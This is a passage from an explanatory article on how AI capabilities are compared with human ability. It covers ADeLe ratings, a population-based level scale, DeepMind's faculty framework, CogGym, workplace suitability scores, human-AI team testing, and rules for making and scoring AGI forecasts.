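ADeLe does as well as the slower method on familiar tasks and better on unfamiliar ones. Once the questions have ratings, building the predictor for a model takes about four seconds on a laptop chip, compared with 300 hours on a graphics processor for the other method.

Still, the predictions are less accurate on unfamiliar tasks, where people need them most, since a company usually wants to know how an AI will do on work that no benchmark covers. For OpenAI's o1, the AUROC fell from 0.85 on familiar tasks to 0.71 on unfamiliar benchmarks. Zhou and colleagues think this is partly because too few of their questions were difficult for the best models. Models have improved a lot since then, so the same questions would be even less informative about today's models.

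Microsoft's announcement says that ADeLe predicts performance on new tasks with about 88% accuracy for models like GPT-4o. That number probably comes from GPT-4o's AUROC of 0.88 on familiar tasks. But AUROC isn't the percentage of correct predictions, and it was 0.83 for GPT-4o on unfamiliar benchmarks.

The ratings also help researchers check what a benchmark tests. Zhou and colleagues found that a set of civil service exam questions, meant to measure logical reasoning, placed considerable demands on most of the other abilities too. Some benchmarks for reasoning about time had questions that were all nearly equally difficult, so they could hardly distinguish a good model from a very good one. On the project's website, *ADeLe v1.0*, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence publishes the rating instructions and invites other researchers to apply them to new benchmarks.

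No human test results go into calculating a model's ability, so an ability of 4.3 shows how the model compares with other models but not with people. Level 4 in knowledge may also be much rarer or much more common among people than level 4 in reasoning.

### Tying the levels to the world's population

Romero and colleagues want to give ADeLe's levels a human meaning. They define the level of a question as

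level = −log_B(p),

where p is the share of the world's population who would answer it correctly. The base B is the factor by which success gets rarer with each level. Solving for p gives p = 1/B^level, so if B is 10, one person in 1,000 can answer a level 3 question.

ADeLe originally assumed a base (B) of about 10 for every demand, but Romero and colleagues found that the bases differ greatly. For knowledge, B is about 5.1, so about one person in 133 would succeed at level 3 (5.1³ ≈ 133). For volume, B is about 32, so only about one person in 33,000 would. A model that reached level 3 on both would therefore be much more unusual by human standards in its capacity for long tasks than in its knowledge.

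These examples use only the base, which comes from the slope of a straight line fitted to the data. The lines don't start at zero, and this makes a big difference. For knowledge, the fitted line is

0.5 − log₁₀(p) = 0.80 + 0.71 × level.

At level 3, this gives about one person in 270 for knowledge, instead of one in 133, and about one in 2,800 for volume, instead of one in 33,000. So level 3 in volume is about 10 times as rare as level 3 in knowledge using the full lines, but about 250 times as rare using the bases alone.

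For some demands, the level hardly affects how many people succeed. The base for spatial reasoning is 1.26, so by the simple formula half of all people would succeed at level 3 and nearly a third at level 5. The line for understanding other minds slopes the wrong way, as if people found higher-rated questions easier. Its base would be less than 1, so the formula would predict that more than 100% of people succeed. Romero and colleagues think they probably had too few questions at levels 3 and 4 to estimate this line properly.

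### Where the world's scores come from

The biggest problem is finding p, because nobody has given these questions to a representative sample of the world's population. Romero and colleagues have language models estimate it. For example, on PISA, an international test of 15-year-olds, 19% of the students correctly calculated a man's walking speed from the length of his steps. The language model receives the question, this percentage and a description of the students, and estimates how many people worldwide would succeed, allowing for differences in age, schooling and health, and for how much people forget after leaving school.

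Nobody knows the true answer, so Romero and colleagues tested the language models on an easier version of the problem. They gave the models the results of one subgroup of test-takers, such as women or people from one country, and asked them to estimate the results of everyone who took the test. The table compares these estimates with the simplest alternative, assuming that everyone did as well as the subgroup.

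| | ICAR (reasoning puzzles) | TIMSS (school maths and science) |
|---|---|---|
| Average error of the language models | 0.03–0.04 | 0.12–0.16 |
| Average error of the raw subgroup scores | 0.07 | 0.13 |
| Correlation of the models' estimates with the truth | 0.92–0.98 | 0.53–0.71 |
| Correlation of the raw subgroup scores with the truth | 0.95 | 0.83 |

An error of 0.03 means that an estimate was off by three percentage points. On ICAR, the language models cut the error roughly in half. On TIMSS, their estimates were mostly no more accurate than the raw scores and correlated less closely with the truth, so the raw scores were a better guide to which questions people find hardest.

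The TIMSS estimates were also much less accurate for some countries than for others. Their correlation with the true values was a moderate 0.59 for a group that included the United States, England and Australia, but practically zero (0.02) for a group that included Singapore, South Korea, Egypt and Indonesia. Most of the world's population lives outside the English-speaking countries, so these estimates are a poor basis for a scale that is supposed to represent everyone.

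Even the good result on ICAR is weak evidence about the world's population. In the largest study behind it with known locations, the average participant was 26 and about three-quarters lived in the United States. Estimating this group's overall performance from its women's results is much easier than estimating how eight billion people would do.

Romero and colleagues' results for the UK Biobank reasoning test, taken by British adults aged 40 to 69, give a sense of how uncertain the world estimates are. Those from DeepSeek's model differed from the British results by 18 percentage points on average, and those from Grok 3 differed by 41. The two sets of estimates must therefore differ by at least 23 points on average, so at least one set is badly wrong.

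The plan is still a good one. If it worked, "human level" in reasoning would describe how many people can do what the AI does, and researchers could place any group of people on the same scale as the AI. But this will require human data from many more countries and very large samples at the higher levels. If one person in 2,800 can answer a question, only about ten people in a sample of 28,000 will be able to answer it.

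### Testing a representative group of people

The Google DeepMind framework by Burnell and colleagues is much less demanding, because it requires a representative sample only of adults with a secondary education, not of the whole world. Its tests would cover perception, generating output (such as speech or movement), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing what one knows), executive functions (such as planning), problem solving, and social cognition.

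For each of these ten faculties, researchers would report the percentage of people the AI outperforms. This solves one of ADeLe's problems, because outperforming 90% of people means the same for memory as for reasoning. Burnell and colleagues also want to keep the questions secret, so that developers can't train on them, and want an independent organisation to check the tests and results. Each faculty should have several tests in different formats, because the format alone can raise or lower scores.

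The lower of their two thresholds, scoring above the median person on all ten faculties, is stricter than it sounds. Half of the sample is above the median on any one faculty. If the faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 (2¹⁰) would be above it on all ten. People who are good at one mental task tend to be good at others, so the real proportion would be higher, but most people would still fail. An AI could miss this threshold because of one weak faculty and still have a better overall profile than most adults. The total score that Hendrycks and colleagues use could hide such a weakness.

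Burnell and colleagues would test the whole AI system, including any built-in tools, because people will use the whole system and developers often don't reveal enough about its parts for anyone to test them separately. They acknowledge that this is a bit like concluding that a person becomes more intelligent when given a calculator.

So far the framework is only a plan. The paper profiles hypothetical systems, and there are few good tests of learning, attention, metacognition and social cognition. In March 2026 Burnell and colleagues launched a public competition to create such tests. Until researchers have built them and given them to people, nobody can use the framework to say how close AI is to human level.

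### Whether AI answers as people do

*COGGYM* (Wu, Wang et al., 2026) already has results for people and 50 AI models from 258 psychology experiments. But it measures how closely a model's answers resemble people's, not how good the answers are. Many of the experiments have no correct answer. For instance, participants might be asked how much blame each person deserves for an accident that several people helped cause.

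CogGym makes it easier to test people and models under the same conditions. A single file describes each experiment, and software turns it into both a web page for people and a prompt for models, with closely matched instructions and answer options. An AI agent drafts the file, and a researcher compares the result with the original experiment and asks for corrections. This takes about an hour per experiment, which is quick enough for other researchers to add their own.

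The best model's average answers accounted for 59% of the variation in people's average answers in experiments that used only text, 58% for images, and 43% for video. When Wu and colleagues split the human participants into random halves and compared the two halves, the figures were between 92% and 95%.

This makes the gap look somewhat larger than it probably is, because two halves of one study have more in common than two separate studies. Wu and colleagues also repeated 15 of the experiments with 521 new people. The new people's answers accounted for 84% of the variation in the original ones, while answers from Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro accounted for 62%. The difference is still large, so noisy human data can't explain all of it.

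Models might also differ from people because they are better at the tasks. Only 11 of the experiments had a measure of accuracy. In these, people averaged 79% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 73%, and the difference could easily be due to chance. This is some evidence that the model isn't much more accurate than people, but 11 experiments are too few to tell whether the same is true of the other 247.

Wu and colleagues found that models have become more humanlike much more slowly than they have improved on mathematics and coding benchmarks. This doesn't mean that human-level AI is further away than those benchmarks suggest, because a model that assigns blame differently from most people could still do most people's jobs. CogGym is more relevant to predicting people's reactions, such as when a company tests an advert on simulated customers.

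### Matching AI to particular jobs

An employer mostly wants to know which tasks an AI could take on. In *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*, Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026) combine a profile of the AI's capabilities with a description of what the work requires. They used a version of ADeLe's method to estimate the profiles of six AI systems from more than 19,000 benchmark questions.

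For the other half, they surveyed 410 employees in six kinds of work, from warehousing to marketing. Each employee chose the five most important activities in their job and designed a "robot helper" for each one by dividing 100 points among the five abilities it would need most.

The survey asks employees about their own work instead of what AI can do. This is sensible because people know their jobs much better than they know the latest models. What a job requires also changes more slowly than what AI can do, so when a new model comes out, an employer needs a new profile of the model but can keep the description of the work.

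The score for how well an AI suits an activity is

S = θ₁^w₁ × θ₂^w₂ × …,

where each θ is one of the AI's abilities and each w is the importance of that ability. The weights add up to 1. Suppose an activity depends equally on planning and language. An AI with an ability of 10 in both gets a score of 10. An AI with 4 in planning and 25 in language also gets 10, since √(4 × 25) = 10. If the job can't be done with less than 8 in planning, only the first AI is any use, but the scores are identical.

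Prunty and colleagues therefore suggest using the scores to decide where a trial of AI is worth running, and don't present them as chances of success. Similarly, an aptitude test can produce a shortlist of job candidates but can't replace a probationary period.

Employees considered planning one of the most important abilities for nearly every activity. The AI systems generally scored highest in factual knowledge, language and social understanding, and lower in planning actions and reasoning about objects, although Gemini 3.1 Pro was far ahead of the others in planning. Prunty and colleagues acknowledge that the same level on two abilities needn't be equally demanding, so their scores can't really confirm the common impression that AI knows a lot and plans badly, even though they fit it. A scale like the one Romero and colleagues propose would make it possible to compare a system's abilities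 with each other.

None of the employees took the tests that the AI systems took, so the method can help an employer choose between two AI systems, but not yet between an AI and a person. Prunty and colleagues say people could answer a suitable selection of the same questions, and having them do so seems the obvious next step.

### Testing people and AI together

Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* that testing whether AI working alone can outperform people encourages developers to build AI that replaces people. They want evaluators to test teams of people and AI instead, so that developers have a reason to build AI that makes people better at what they do.

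Developers pay attention to popular benchmarks, so changing the tests could plausibly change what they build. Testing people and AI as a team also fits how most people use AI at work, and it is the right way to study some risks, such as an untrained person making a weapon with a chatbot's help.

But a team's score doesn't show what either member contributed. The table gives invented results for doctors diagnosing patients in two hospitals.

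| | Doctor alone | AI alone | Doctor with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| First hospital | 70% | 60% | 85% |
| Second hospital | 70% | 90% | 85% |

Two hospitals could have doctor-AI teams that do equally well. In the first, the doctor and the AI catch each other's mistakes, and patients would suffer if either stopped working on the cases. In the second, the doctor sometimes overrules the AI when it is right, and patients would be better off with the AI alone. An evaluator who tested only the teams couldn't tell the hospitals apart.

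Team tests alone would also leave out what AI can do without supervision. Anyone forecasting when AI will replace a group of workers, or worried about AI agents acting on their own, needs to know this. And a team's result depends on the person in it, so evaluators would still have to decide which people to test and how much practice to give them with the AI. The best solution is to test the person, the AI and the team on the same tasks, even though it costs more.

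### Rules for stating a forecast

Forecasters don't have to wait for these methods, because they can already make their own claims much easier to check.

A forecaster should first fix the comparison group, the tasks, the conditions and the passing mark, before the results are in. The checklist for human baselines by Wei and colleagues is a good guide to what to specify about the people in the comparison group. The forecaster should also name someone to decide whether the forecast came true, and explain what happens if the test changes. Ajeya Cotra's time horizon forecasts became hard to score when METR introduced new tasks. Cotra could have avoided this by naming the version of the test and adding a fallback measure in case METR stopped using that version.

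Forecasters should also give probabilities. Someone who says AGI will arrive in 2028 might mean that it is almost certain by then or that it is slightly more likely than not. A forecast of a 20% chance by 2028, 50% by 2032 and 80% by 2045 is more informative because it shows how unsure the forecaster is.

A forecast should show how its date changes when one choice changes and the others stay the same. In the earlier example with METR's time horizons, the choice of finish line mattered far more than errors in measuring how long the tasks take humans. Showing this lets anyone who disagrees with the forecast see that they should focus on the finish line.

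Finally, somebody has to keep score. A common method is the Brier score, which is

(p − o)²,

where p is the probability the forecaster gave and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. For example, Todd's 7% forecast for AI solving a major open mathematics problem gets a score of (0.07 − 1)², or about 0.86, because AI has solved one. Somebody who had said 50% would have scored 0.25.

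One bad score proves little, since events with a 7% chance should happen 7% of the time. The average over many predictions is much better evidence. Suppose a forecaster gives ten events a 90% chance each, and nine of them happen. The average score is 0.09, far better than the 0.25 that anyone can get by always saying 50%. Comparing forecasters with a simple extrapolation of the current trend is also useful, because it shows whether their judgment improves on that extrapolation.

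Forecasters should be free to change their minds, but their old predictions have to stay on the record with their own scores. Otherwise someone can keep moving a deadline back by a year and never be wrong. Forecasters should also pair distant predictions with nearer ones. Nobody can score a forecast of AGI in 2040 yet, but someone who makes that forecast should also expect certain things to happen, or not to happen, in 2027.

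### Rewriting a vague claim

In the claim "AI is now at PhD level, so AGI is two years away," the description of the present, the prediction, and the inference from one to the other are all vague.

| Part of the claim | What it leaves open |
|---|---|
| "AI" | Which system, with which tools |
| "PhD level" | Which people, on which tasks, under what conditions, and how well the AI has to do |
| "so" | How much the first claim matters to the second |
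| "AGI" | Which definition, and who decides |
| "two years away" | How likely it is by then |

In December 2026, a forecaster who believes something like this could write the following instead:

1. On 100 unpublished research problems in chemistry, each about a day's work for a specialist, GPT-6.2 Astra will solve a larger share than chemists with PhDs do on average. Three chemists will try each problem, in their own speciality. They and the model will have the same instructions, software and reference works, and the same number of attempts. Other chemists will mark the solutions without knowing who wrote them.
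2. There is a 50% chance that by 31 December 2028 an AI system will score above the median of at least 1,000 representative adults with a secondary education on all ten of Google DeepMind's faculties. An independent organisation will run the tests and keep the questions secret. If nobody has run such tests by then, three judges named today will decide whether a system would have passed.
3. If the first statement turns out to be false, the chance in the second falls to 40%.

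Checking the first statement would take about 300 days of chemists' time, but a failure would be informative. The second uses one definition of AGI, and people who define AGI as AI that can do any job would need a different test. The third shows how much the forecaster's belief about AGI depends on the comparison with PhDs. A drop from 50% to 40% means that the belief rests mostly on something else, and readers should ask what that is.

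The forecaster could then add how the probability changes with the finish line. These numbers are invented, like the 50% above.

| Finish line | Chance by the end of 2028 |
|---|---|
| Above the median on nine of the ten faculties | 65% |
| Above the median on all ten | 50% |
| In the 99th percentile on all ten | 25% |

Somebody who expects a much longer wait can fill in the same table. If they give the middle row a 10% chance, their Brier score will be 0.01 if no system passes by the deadline and 0.81 if one does. The first forecaster will get 0.25 either way.
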